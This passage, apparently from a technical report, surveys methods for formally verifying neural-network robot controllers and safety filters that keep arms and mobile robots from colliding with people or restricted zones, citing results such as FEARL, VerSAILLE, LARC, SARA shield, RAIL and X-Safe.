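The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The network with 138 million parameters was manageable because each problem concerned small changes to one image. The transformers, which have the same basic design as the language models inside vision-language-action models, were harder despite being about 1,800 times smaller. The collision-avoidance networks are closest to a small robot controller. Some of their problems originally took days or never finished, but three solvers now settle all 186 with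 a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Rules about camera images cover only a small range of images. In one set of problems, the task is to determine whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves by a distance on the order of 0.01 mm. A rule about nearby people would have to cover far more images, and it would still be hard to define in pixels.

One way around this is to attach an image generator to the network. In another set of problems, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The combined network has only five inputs, so engineers can state the rule in metres. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. But such a proof covers only the pictures the generator can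 produce, and a real camera may produce others.

### Mistakes by the solvers

Solvers are complicated programs and sometimes give wrong answers. The competition organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

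The contest can miss faulty proofs, because a proof counts as correct unless another solver produces a valid counterexample. On the transformer problems, a solver called ACT reported proofs for all 200, and α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. Nobody refuted any of ACT's answers, but the problem setters had removed most of the problems that had counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose a faulty solver. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest.

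A plant can run two independent solvers on the same rule. It should also leave a margin, because solvers often reason about exact numbers while the robot's computer rounds them. If the speed limit is 0.25, proving that v ≤ 0.24 is safer than proving that v ≤ 0.25. In the longer term, the organisers want solvers to output proofs that can be checked separately.

### Choosing among 780 robot controllers

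In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) applied these methods to the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot. They trained 780 networks to drive it to a target without a map. Each network had nine inputs: seven distances from a laser sensor, plus the direction and distance of the target. It had two layers of 16 neurons and three possible actions: drive forward, turn left or turn right.

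All 780 networks had succeeded in at least 96% of attempts during training, so their success rates gave little reason to prefer one over another. The team used a solver to check whether each network could ever drive the robot forward into an obstacle when it could still turn. They also searched for endless loops in which the robot alternates between turning left and right. That search has to include several copies of the network, because each action changes the next input. When the team ran flagged networks on a real robot, the faults occurred there too.

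### A cooling tower at CERN

In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues checked a network intended for the cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The network runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged type of computer that controls most factory equipment. It imitates an optimisation method that needs too much memory and computing power for a PLC. It has four layers of eight neurons and selects an operating mode and a fan speed from three temperatures.

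One rule required the fan to run at 60 to 100% of full speed whenever the tower was in ventilation mode. The team found temperatures at which the network broke this rule and reproduced the fault by running the PLC code in the manufacturer's simulator. The network was a preliminary version that CERN had not put into service.

The team compared several tools. PLCverif, which analyses the PLC code itself, took 41 minutes to check the fan rule, and the general logic solver Z3 took 17. A specialised network solver, nnenum, took under a second on the questions it could handle, but the team first had to translate the network into another format, split it in two and leave out its final step. PLCverif needed no such changes and could also check the code for numerical overflow, which it ruled out in 11 seconds.

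Because the inputs were rounded to a tenth of a degree, the team could also test all 273,921 combinations. This took 288 seconds, far less time than PLCverif, and is a valid proof for those rounded inputs. It is practical only because there are three inputs with narrow ranges. At the same rate, checking the 10²⁴ boxes for a six-joint arm would take about 33 trillion years.

The software around the network also needs checking, because a proof about the network can miss mistakes in that software. Networks often work with scaled numbers. If an output of 1 stands for 1.5 m/s and a technician changes the scale to 3 m/s, a proof that the output never exceeds 1 is still correct, but it now allows commands of up to 3 m/s. *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Yan and colleagues, 2025) includes this scaling in a formal model of the robot's control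 software. It uses the solver Marabou for the network and the general proof assistant Isabelle for the rest, and proves theorems that justify combining the two.

### FEARL: a small network with the last word

No current solver can handle a whole vision-language-action model. Even SmolVLA, a small one, has a backbone of about 256 million parameters, over 3,000 times as many as the transformers in the competition. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents a framework called FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), which avoids this problem by dividing the robot's controller in two.

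A large network, the controller, processes the camera image and the instruction. It passes a message of 12 to 128 numbers to a small network, the safety module, which has two layers of 32 neurons. The safety module also receives a few readings from safety sensors, such as laser distances or the robot's position. It chooses the action, so it is the only network that needs a proof.

The proof has to hold for every message the controller could send. A mathematical function keeps each number in the message between −1 and 1, so the possible messages form a box. The property is then:

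if the sensor readings are in region R, the action is not in the forbidden set for R, whatever the message

If this holds, the safety module will not choose a forbidden action even if the large network misreads the instruction or mistakes a person for a shelf. But this requires the safety module to follow the rules using only its sensors.

The researchers tried FEARL on three simulated tasks:

- **Playground:** a disc moves around a square arena and must not move towards an edge when it is in the outer 10%.
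- **Indoor navigation:** a wheeled Stretch 2 robot has 11 laser distances. If something ahead is within 0.2 m, it must not drive forward. If something on the left is that close, it must neither drive forward nor turn left, and likewise on the right.
- **Outdoor navigation:** a four-legged Unitree GO2 must not walk towards an edge of its workspace when it is within 2 m of it.

They ran the indoor task with two controllers, a custom one and one based on SmolVLA.

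### How FEARL's filter uses the proof

Because a trained network rarely obeys every rule for every input, the verification program, ε-ProVe, divides the safety module's inputs into boxes and certifies those in which the module obeys all the rules. While the robot runs, a filter lets the action through unchanged if the current input lies in a certified box. Otherwise, the filter checks the action against the rules and replaces it if it is forbidden.

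| Task | Certified share of inputs | Violations without filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

With the filter, no task had any violations. The filter replaced between 0.09% and 1.13% of actions. The researchers call the performance loss small, which is fair for three of the four rows. With SmolVLA, however, success fell by 12 percentage points even though the filter changed only about one action in 90, possibly because a safe replacement can still send the robot the wrong way.

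Verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes, so a plant could repeat it after each retraining of its network. That is much more practical than repeating 60 hours of stopping tests.

The team then put a version of the indoor controller on a real Stretch 2, in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 m. In 18 runs with the filter, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. Without the filter, it succeeded just as often but collided in 27.8% of runs, or 5 out of 18. If the filter made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance of all five collisions falling in the unfiltered runs, so it very probably helped. But 18 runs without a collision show only that the collision rate with the filter is below about 15%, at 95% confidence.

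### What FEARL's certificate covers

The certificate is probabilistic because ε-ProVe judges boxes from sampled points, and a sample can miss a small region where the network breaks a rule. In the simulated tasks, the researchers aimed for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume breaks a rule. The indoor robot makes four decisions per simulated second, so if it encountered all inputs equally often, it could break a rule 57 times an hour without contradicting the certificate. The tests suggest that the real rate is far lower than this worst case, but the certificate alone falls far short of performance level d.

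Real inputs are unevenly spread. The large controller may send similar messages most of the time, and if these fall in a bad region, the robot will encounter that region much more often than its share of the input space would imply.

The certified shares also include inputs to which no rule applies. In the outdoor task, the rules apply only at certain headings near an edge, which make up a quarter of all inputs. Every action is allowed for the rest, so even an untrained network could not break a rule there. The 17.3% of inputs without a certificate could therefore be as much as 69% of those where a rule applies.

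The indoor rules can conflict. If obstacles are within 0.2 m on both the left and the right, the rules forbid all three actions, and the robot has no action for stopping or reversing. Amir and colleagues avoided this problem by asking only about situations in which a turn was still possible.

A proof about sensor readings also assumes that the readings are correct. On the real robot, if the laser gets no valid reading in some direction, the software records 3 m, the maximum range. A surface that reflects no light back to the sensor therefore counts as free space, and the robot could drive into it even though the safety module obeyed every rule. It would be safer to assume that something is there, as with the hidden area behind a stack of pallets.

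FEARL's tests do not cover speed limits or moving people. The robot picks from a few fixed actions, so it does not choose its speed. In the indoor simulation, it drives at no more than 0.25 m/s and makes a decision every 0.25 s. A worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.4 m between two decisions, twice the distance at which the rules take effect.

The same division could still suit the bracket-packing arm. Its safety module would receive the joint readings and the distances to the tray's zone and the nearest person, and output a speed. The rules would then be speed limits such as v ≤ 2d instead of a list of forbidden actions. FEARL's indoor safety module with SmolVLA has about 2,000 parameters, fewer than the collision-avoidance networks that solvers now handle routinely. However, it has 27 inputs, while those networks have five. Engineers could therefore try an exact solver on each box that ε-ProVe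 certifies, and have the filter check every action in the boxes where the solver fails.

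## Proving that the motion stays safe over time

Suppose a solver has proved that the bracket-packing robot's network never commands more than 1.5 m/s, and never more than 0.25 m/s within 0.1 m of the tray's restricted zone. The tool approaches the zone at 1.5 m/s. When it is 0.1 m from the edge, the network commands a standstill. The tool travels another 0.15 m during the reaction time, so it is 0.05 m inside the zone when the arm begins to brake. It stops 0.275 m inside the zone, although every command obeyed both limits.

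To prove that the robot stays safe over time, engineers have to analyze the arm's motion as well as the network, including how each command affects what the network receives next. They can either calculate everywhere the robot could go or find a condition that, once true, stays true.

### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains all the states the robot could be in at a given time. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, compute it in a loop that runs once per control step:

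1. Take a set that contains every state the robot could be in now.
2. Compute all the commands that the network could give in those states.
3. Compute all the states that the robot could pass through under those commands before the next one arrives.
4. Repeat from the states it could be in at the end of the step.

To prove that the motion stays safe, we compute the set of states the robot could reach at each step. If none of these sets overlaps the restricted zone, the robot stays out of it for the whole period. The exact sets are usually impossible to compute, so each step produces a somewhat larger set that certainly contains the true one. If a larger set overlaps the zone, the result is inconclusive, because the robot may not be able to reach the part that overlaps.

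The toy network from the previous section shows how this can go wrong. It commands v = 2d up to a distance of 0.5 m from the zone, and 1 m/s beyond that. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that it issues a command every 0.1 s and that the arm's speed changes at once. Each step then reduces the distance from d to d − 0.1v. If the tool starts between 0.4 and 0.6 m from the zone, its distance develops as follows:

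| Time | True range of distances | Range computed with intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.40 to 0.60 m | 0.40 to 0.60 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.32 to 0.50 m | 0.30 to 0.52 m |
| 0.2 s | 0.26 to 0.40 m | 0.20 to 0.46 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.20 to 0.32 m | 0.11 to 0.42 m |
| 0.4 s | 0.16 to 0.26 m | 0.02 to 0.40 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.13 to 0.20 m | −0.06 to 0.39 m |

The interval method combines the shortest distance, 0.4 m, with the highest speed, 1 m/s, and computes a new shortest distance of 0.3 m. But at 0.4 m the network commands only 0.8 m/s, so the tool ends up at 0.32 m. The next step starts from a range that is already too wide and widens it further. After half a second, the computed range overlaps the restricted zone, although the tool is still at least 0.13 m from it.

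Polynomial zonotopes avoid much of this error by describing distance and speed with shared variables. For example, the distances from 0.2 to 0.4 m are d = 0.3 + 0.1α, where α can be anything from −1 to 1. The network's command is then v = 0.6 + 0.2α and the next distance is 0.24 + 0.08α, which gives the exact range of 0.16 to 0.32 m, whereas intervals would give 0.12 to 0.36 m.

An ordinary zonotope allows only linear terms like these. A polynomial zonotope also allows squares and products, so it can represent curved sets and follow a network's output more closely. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input x can be anywhere from −1 to 1. The straight-line approximation that Kochdumper and colleagues describe needs an error band 0.5 wide, while the curve (x + 1)²/4 needs a band half as wide. Their method was much faster than the competing tools on all but two of their benchmarks. It took 7 s on the benchmark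 with the most state variables, an aeroplane with 12.

### Why the proof covers a limited time

Even good approximations add a little error at every neuron and every step, and that error carries over into the next step. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, measured the effect on a quadrotor drone flown by a neural network. Over long periods, the computed sets became infinitely large in 42% of runs. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduced this to 24%. In the remaining runs, at five times the original duration, the sets typically had 18.6 times the volume estimated by sampling, or 6.2 times with splitting. Shen and Chou also trained networks to keep these sets small, which made the networks much easier to verify and only slightly worse at their tasks.

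A proof of this kind usually covers a fixed number of steps. A proof that covers one second doesn't rule out a collision in the next, and a packing robot runs for whole shifts. If the computed set of reachable states stops growing, however, the proof can cover all later steps.

For example, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2021) consider a vehicle whose speed must never exceed a limit in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*. A network receives the current speed among its inputs, and its output controls the acceleration, which changes the speed it receives next. Their method alternates between two analyses. One determines which inputs the surrounding program can pass to the network, and the other determines which outputs the network can return for those inputs.

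Suppose a network for the example arm commands an acceleration of 2 × (1.5 − v) m/s² every 0.1 s, where v is the current speed in m/s. If the speed is between 0 and 1.5 m/s, the acceleration is between 0 and 3 m/s². Treating speed and acceleration as independent intervals would allow a new speed of up to 1.8 m/s. Accounting for how acceleration depends on speed gives a new speed of 0.8v + 0.3, which is between 0.3 and 1.5 m/s. This range lies inside the original one, so the speed stays at or below 1.5 m/s after any number of steps.

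Christakis and colleagues used the speed bound only as an illustration. They tested the method on 26 versions of a simpler problem, in which a vehicle moves across a grid for up to 50 steps. In their main example, they proved that the vehicle would reach its goal without crashing from most starting positions. An analysis that let the network return any output could not prove that the vehicle would avoid a crash.

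### A braking envelope that holds forever

An invariant is a condition that, once true, stays true after every step, such as "the speed is between 0 and 1.5 m/s." With a suitable invariant, engineers need to examine only one step instead of thousands.

For the restricted zone, they can start with an envelope, a rule that permits many different commands and is safe whichever of them a controller picks. The stopping-distance formula provides one:

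v·T + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Suppose again that the speed changes at once at each control step, and that the next command arrives within T seconds. Before then the tool travels at most v·T, which the envelope keeps at or below d. The tool is therefore still outside the zone when the next command is due, and the controller can always command a speed of zero. This argument holds for any controller that stays inside the envelope, whether or not it uses a neural network.

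It remains to check the toy network, with T = 0.1 s and a = 5 m/s²:

- From 0 to 0.5 m, v = 2d and the left side is 0.2d + 0.4d². This is at most 0.4d, which is never more than d.
- From 0.5 to 1 m, v = 1 and the left side is 0.2 m, which is less than d.

The network satisfies the envelope for every d from 0 to 1 m. It also never commands motion away from the zone, so d can't grow beyond the checked range. The tool therefore stays out of the zone indefinitely. The interval method could not prove this for even half a second.

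A real arm's speed doesn't change at once. The toy network commands 0.2 m/s at a distance of 0.1 m, which the envelope permits, but the arm may still be moving at 1.5 m/s. Without the simplification, the actual speed has to be part of the invariant:

v²/(2a) ≤ d

This means that the arm could still stop in time if it braked now. If the controller chooses an acceleration u for the next T seconds, the arm must still be able to stop afterwards:

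v·T + u·T²/2 + (v + u·T)²/(2a) ≤ d

The first two terms are the distance travelled during the step, and the third is the braking distance from the speed at the end of it. For u = 0, the condition is the familiar stopping-distance formula. At 1.0 m/s, the example arm needs these distances:

| Command for the next 0.1 s | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 0.10 m |
| Hold the speed | 0.20 m |
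| Accelerate at 4 m/s² | 0.32 m |

Full braking is always permitted if the invariant holds at the start. In the example that opened this section, the invariant did not hold, because braking from 1.5 m/s takes 0.225 m and only 0.1 m was left. The network now also needs the actual speed as an input, and the model must include the arm's delay in responding to commands.

### Checking a network against a proved envelope

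Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn this approach into a general method called VerSAILLE. Differential dynamic logic is a language for proofs about systems in which a computer makes decisions at intervals and physical motion continues in between. A typical statement in it has the form:

safe start → [(controller; motion)*] no collision

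The star means any number of repetitions, so the statement covers unlimited time. The method has three steps:

1. Engineers prove that an envelope is safe, using a theorem prover called KeYmaera X. For a car following another, the envelope might always permit full braking and permit acceleration only if enough distance remains.
2. Software derives a formula from the envelope that specifies which outputs are permitted for each input.
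3. A network verifier searches for an input that satisfies the invariant but leads to a forbidden output.

If the search proves that no such input exists, a theorem guarantees that the system with the network is as safe as the envelope. The verifier doesn't have to simulate any motion, because the first proof already covers it.

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but braking distance depends on the square of the speed. For the toy network, v is between 0 and 1, so v² is never greater than v. The envelope therefore holds whenever 0.1v + 0.1v ≤ d, or v ≤ 5d, which a standard solver can prove. But such a substitute is stricter than the real condition, so it may produce false counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues' second contribution, Mosaic, divides the problem into linear pieces and then checks each apparent counterexample against the exact condition.

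They applied the method to eight networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft in level flight, with one network for each previous piece of advice. They proved two networks safe and found between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe input regions in each of the other six. In one case, the pilot had been told to climb and the network switched to a descent, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. These networks have 270 ReLU neurons, the most that the team had verified.

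### A car controller that passed its tests

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the same logic to a car that must not hit the one in front. A network chooses whether the car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. The proved condition has the same form as the one for the arm, but it also includes the stopping distance of the car in front and allows the reaction time and braking force to vary within limits.

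The team trained a network in a driving simulator and searched for inputs that led to violations. They then ran the simulator from those inputs, once with normal traffic and once with the front car braking hard. They also trained a second, smaller network on far more emergency braking.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with violations | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes in normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
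| Crashes when the front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |

The crash counts come from starting points the verifier selected for being dangerous, so they are not accident rates. The second network had no crashes in 1,000 ordinary test runs with the front car braking hard, which showed that crashes were rare from typical starting points. But thousands of other starting points led to a crash, which is a strong argument against a plant relying on such tests alone.

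### The gap between model and simulator

Some of the problems came from differences between the mathematical model and the simulator. In the model, the "brake" command always slowed a moving car, but in the simulator's original configuration it lowered a target speed by one step. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, braking lowered the target to 15 m/s and the car sped up. Prebet and colleagues had to change this setting and train new networks before the proof could apply.

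The simulator also gave the car its full braking force every time, although the specification allowed for weaker brakes. The front car rarely braked hard, so the first network had little chance to learn how to respond. When the team tested that network with weaker brakes and a front car that braked hard, the car crashed in 99.6% of runs, even though every run began in a state where a crash was avoidable.

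In simulation, the second network's car crashed 221 times despite making an emergency stop, which the proof had ruled out. These false crashes occurred because the simulator calculated motion in coarse time steps. With finer steps, they disappeared, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained. The same error would affect the example arm. If a simulator updates the arm every 0.1 s and uses the speed at the start of each step, braking from 1.5 m/s appears to take 0.30 m instead of 0.225 m.

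Prebet and colleagues treat the model as correct and the simulator as wrong. They acknowledge that the reverse can be true, so a plant has to compare both with the real arm.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function expresses an invariant as a number. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, give the standard definition. The function B(x) must be negative in every unsafe state x. Wherever it is zero or positive, some available command must satisfy

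rate of change of B ≥ −α·B

for a positive constant α (the general definition also allows other increasing functions of B). The closer B is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. At zero it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative.

For the example arm, the braking invariant gives B = d − v²/(2a). Suppose α is 5 per second and the tool moves towards the zone at 1.0 m/s. At a distance of 0.3 m, B is 0.2 and the arm may hold its speed. At 0.2 m, B is 0.1 and the arm must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. At 0.1 m, B is zero and it must brake at the full 5 m/s². The arm therefore starts to slow gently before it needs an emergency stop. Engineers can also use a function like B to correct commands while the robot runs.

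For more complicated systems, a suitable formula is hard to find, so researchers often train a neural network to act as the barrier function and then have to verify that network too. Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into small regions and calculate bounds on the function and its slope in each one. Where the bounds are inconclusive, they split the region again. One network with two layers of 64 neurons took 1.7 s to verify, compared with 635 s using an older solver. Another of the same size took 36 minutes and about three million regions, so the difficulty of verification depends heavily on the system the network describes.

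*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot controllers, stresses that a neural approximation of a valid barrier function comes with no guarantee without this separate step. For robot arms, *Neural Configuration-Space Barriers for Manipulation Planning and Control* (2025) uses a learned barrier function in the space of joint angles and treats its error as an uncertainty that the controller must allow for. This is sensible, but the result depends on how well the estimated uncertainty covers the real error.

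### From cars to arms with six or seven joints

The braking argument for a car also applies to any single point on an arm. The distance to the vehicle ahead corresponds to the distance from the tool or elbow to a zone, and the car's brakes correspond to the arm's guaranteed deceleration. Full braking is still a good fallback because slowing the arm along its planned path slows every point on it together, although a category 0 stop does not guarantee that the arm stays on that path.

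The geometry is much harder for a robot arm than for the car. The proof for the car needs two positions and two speeds, while a six-joint arm has six angles and six speeds. The distance from the elbow to a zone depends on sines and cosines of those angles, but Mosaic handles only polynomial conditions. Engineers can simplify the problem by giving the network the distances directly, but they then have to prove separately that the software calculates them correctly.

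Recent proofs for robot arms solve parts of this problem. *LARC* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) verifies that every link of a six-joint arm stays more than 10 mm from fixed obstacles along a planned path. The software takes the arm's posture in the middle of a time interval and enlarges each link by the furthest it could move in half that interval. For a link moving at up to 1 m/s, a 0.2 s interval adds 0.1 m on every side. If the enlarged link comes too close to an obstacle, the software halves the interval and repeats the check.

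LARC certified 112 of 160 simulated paths, typically in 82 ms each. A conventional check of about 158,000 postures found collisions on 21 paths, none of which LARC had certified. LARC also rejected 27 of the 139 paths on which the conventional check had found no collision. A plant would lose some usable movements, but the proof would rule out collisions between sampled postures on certified paths. The proof assumes that the arm follows the planned path exactly, and it does not involve a network that reacts to new observations.

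*Spatiotemporal Tubes for Probabilistic Temporal Reach-Avoid-Stay Task in Uncertain Dynamic Environment* (2025) reports pick-and-place trials on a real Franka Research 3, an arm with seven joints. The end of the arm took a wider detour around whichever of two obstacles had the less certain position. The method's guarantee is probabilistic, so it allows some chance of failure.

Shen and Chou's simulated arm, which has ten joints and moves in a plane, appears to be the largest in this recent work. They computed its reachable sets over one second, with an uncertainty of 0.1 radians per second in the joint speeds. The computed range of positions for the end of the arm was 75% wider in one direction and 96% wider in the other than the range they found with 100,000 samples. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced the excess to 53% and 44%, and the calculation still took only 0.4 s. The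 test measured how tight the sets were and did not check whether the arm avoided a zone.

None of these results proves that a neural network steering a six-joint arm will keep every link out of a restricted zone indefinitely. A plant can get closer to such a proof by using a small network or a fixed formula to limit the arm's speed, and proving that this limiter keeps the arm within a braking envelope.

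## Checking each command while the robot runs

A safety filter can protect people from a large vision-language-action model even though the model has far too many parameters for any solver to verify. Suppose the arm has a safe fallback, such as a braking manoeuvre that stops it before it reaches anyone. The filter lets a command through only if the arm will still have a safe fallback afterwards. Otherwise, the arm uses the fallback it already has. The arm therefore stays safe whatever the network commands.

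Engineers therefore only have to prove two things: that the filter never approves a command that would leave the arm without a safe fallback, and that the fallback works on the real arm. A plant can retrain the network without repeating either proof. The guarantee still depends on accurate sensors, correct braking figures and reliable hardware.

### One cycle of a failsafe planner

A failsafe planner is a filter that always keeps a verified stop in reserve. Pereira and Althoff, in *Safety Control of Robots under Computed Torque Control Using Reachable Sets*, developed one for arms near people. It repeats these steps several times a second:

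1. Take the next short piece of motion that the controller proposes.
2. Append a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a standstill.
3. Compute all the space the arm could occupy during this plan, allowing for errors in its motion.
4. Compute all the space the person could reach in the same time.
5. If the two don't overlap while the arm is moving, execute the proposed piece and store the braking manoeuvre.
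6. Otherwise, carry out the braking manoeuvre stored in the previous cycle.

Suppose the example arm is moving towards the worker at 1.0 m/s, each piece of motion lasts 0.1 s, and the calculation takes no time. The arm would travel 0.1 m during the piece and another 0.1 m while braking for 0.2 s. In those 0.3 s the worker could walk 0.48 m. Adding the 0.2 m allowance for reach and position errors brings the required distance to 0.88 m, so the planner approves the plan if the worker is 1.0 m away.

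If the worker then walks straight at the arm, the gap is 0.74 m when the next piece is due. The new plan also needs 0.88 m, so the planner rejects it and the arm brakes. It stops 0.32 m from the worker, 0.12 m more than the allowance.

The 0.88 m equals the protective separation distance at that speed because the arm is heading straight for the worker. If the arm were moving sideways or away, the planner could approve the motion at a shorter distance.

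In the previous cycle, the planner stored a stop that it had checked against everything the worker could do before the arm came to rest. If the next calculation takes too long, the arm follows that stop, so it never has to work one out in an emergency. The arm begins at a standstill, which counts as safe, and each cycle either stores a new verified stop or uses the old one. The arm therefore always has a verified stop, and the guarantee holds for as long as it runs.

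Pereira and Althoff tested the planner in simulation on a PUMA 560, an older six-joint arm, with a light curtain to detect people. When the arm could only continue or stop, its movements took 58 to 64% longer on average. When it could also slow down and speed up again, they took 22 to 26% longer. But the planner was too slow for a real robot, because each calculation took about 0.4 to 0.5 s on average, while the cycles lasted 0.08 or 0.1 s.

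### How far a person could move

Beckert, Pereira and Althoff, in *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory*, ran a planner of this kind on a real six-joint Schunk arm. Six cameras tracked markers on a person's upper body. They found that the result depended heavily on how fast they assumed the person could move.

When the planner allowed for every movement a person might make, the person had to stand 2 to 3 m away to avoid slowing the arm. When the planner assumed the person moved at the standard 1.6 m/s, the person and the arm could work much closer together. But if the person moved faster than that, it was no longer clear that the arm always stopped in time.

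The team therefore combined two rules. If the person moves at up to 1.6 m/s, the arm must be stationary before they can touch it. If the person moves faster, the arm may still be moving at contact, but no part of it may exceed a low speed limit (0.25 m/s in some trials, 0.1 m/s in others). The arm mostly worked as it did under the 1.6 m/s rule alone, and slowed further when the person was close. Near the limit, the planner switched rapidly between approving and rejecting plans, which slowed the arm just enough.

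### SARA shield and slow contact

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, by Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, describes a later version, SARA shield, which also allows contact while the arm is moving if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough. The energy limit depends on the body part, the shape of the robot part that touches it, and whether the arm could clamp the person.

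Kinetic energy is ½mv², so each limit implies a maximum speed. These are some of the limits, with the speeds they would allow an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg:

| Contact | Energy limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface against a hand | 0.49 J | 0.31 m/s |
| Blunt surface against the face | 0.11 J | 0.15 m/s |
| Edge against a free hand | 0.375 J | 0.27 m/s |
| Edge against a clamped hand | 0.02 J | 0.06 m/s |

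With an edged tool, the arm can move more than four times as fast if it cannot clamp the hand. SARA shield assumes that it can, unless one of these conditions rules it out:

- The person cannot reach any wall, table or second part of the robot that the arm could press them against.
- The gap between the robot part and that surface is wider than the body part.
- The robot part is moving away from the surface.

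To measure how much work the arm could do under these limits, the team recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary arm. They then replayed the movements in simulation while the arm did a pick-and-place job. The table gives the share of its path that the arm completed with a blunt tool, compared with an unrestricted arm:

| Method | Path completed |
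|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Failsafe planner that must stop before contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, using the clamping limits for every contact | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

On a real arm with people working beside it, SARA shield achieved 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for the planner that had to stop before contact.

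The team also drove the arm into a force-measuring device, taking five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts. No measurement exceeded its limit. The arm also struck pendulums of 1.1 to 6.1 kg, and the energy it transferred always stayed below the limit. In the force tests, the team entered the position of the body part by hand, so the results support the energy calculation but don't show that the system can locate a person.

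Motion-capture cameras did that job in the other experiments. SARA shield needs a known bound on the measurement error and delay, which is hard to establish for a camera network that sometimes loses track of a person's forearm. It also assumes that people don't actively move into a painful contact. Such a movement would add energy that the limit doesn't account for.

### Stop, correct or shrink

A filter has to put something in place of an unsafe command. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, distinguishes three methods:

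- **Replacement** substitutes a safe command, often a stop.
- **Projection** substitutes the safe command closest to the original.
- **Masking** shrinks the controller's choices so that only safe ones remain.

Suppose the example arm is 0.2 m from a restricted zone, so it may approach at up to 1.0 m/s, and the network can command any speed from 0 to 1.5 m/s. One form of masking scales the whole range down by a third. The three methods then give these speeds:

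| Network's command | Replacement with a stop | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m/s | 0 | 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.9 m/s | 0.9 m/s | 0.9 m/s | 0.6 m/s |

A stop is the easiest replacement to verify, but the arm can get stuck because the network may issue the same unsafe command again if the scene hasn't changed. Projection keeps the arm moving, but it replaces every command above the speed limit with the fastest one allowed, so the arm often works at the limit. Masking keeps the arm further from the limit but also lowers the speed of commands that were already safe.

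The replacement can also be a different controller. *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (Heydari Shahna and Mattila, 2025) uses one on a 6,000 kg wheeled robot. If the robot strays too far from its intended speed, a monitor switches from the neural network to a less precise but more robust controller. If the disturbance is too strong for that controller as well, a second monitor shuts the robot down. Neither monitor measures the distance to people, so this design would need a separate filter to protect them.

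### RAIL and X-Safe

In *RAIL*, Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to an imitation-trained network when a filter enforces strict limits. Much like a failsafe planner, the filter checks all the space the arm will sweep through during the next few commands, using polynomial zonotopes to cover that space, and then checks that a safe stop can follow. If either check fails, the arm follows its previous backup plan.

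Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, use masking instead. For each command, their software does the following:

1. It picks 1,024 random postures close to the arm's current one and checks each for collisions in a simulator.
2. If too many collide, it cuts away the parts of the region where they lie and samples again, up to 12 times.
3. It scales the command down so that the arm stays in the remaining region.

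If no region passes the test in time, the arm moves towards the middle of the last one, away from the obstacles, instead of stopping.

Beaudin and colleagues compared the two filters on a simulated Franka Panda arm that had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin and drop it into another. They used the same network each time and ran X-Safe for 200 attempts.

| | No filter | RAIL | X-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
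| Successful attempts | 73.3% | 53.2% | 66.4% |
| Time steps in collision | 31.3% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Time steps in which the filter intervened | none | 22.5% | 54.2% |
| Average length of an attempt, in time steps | 911 | 1,245 | 1,057 |

In their text, Beaudin and colleagues give the X-Safe collision figure as 0.02%, not 0.04%. With either figure, X-Safe had far fewer collisions than RAIL, and it reduced the success rate by about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 for RAIL. X-Safe intervened more often than RAIL because masking also slows safe commands near an obstacle, but most of these interventions were probably mild.

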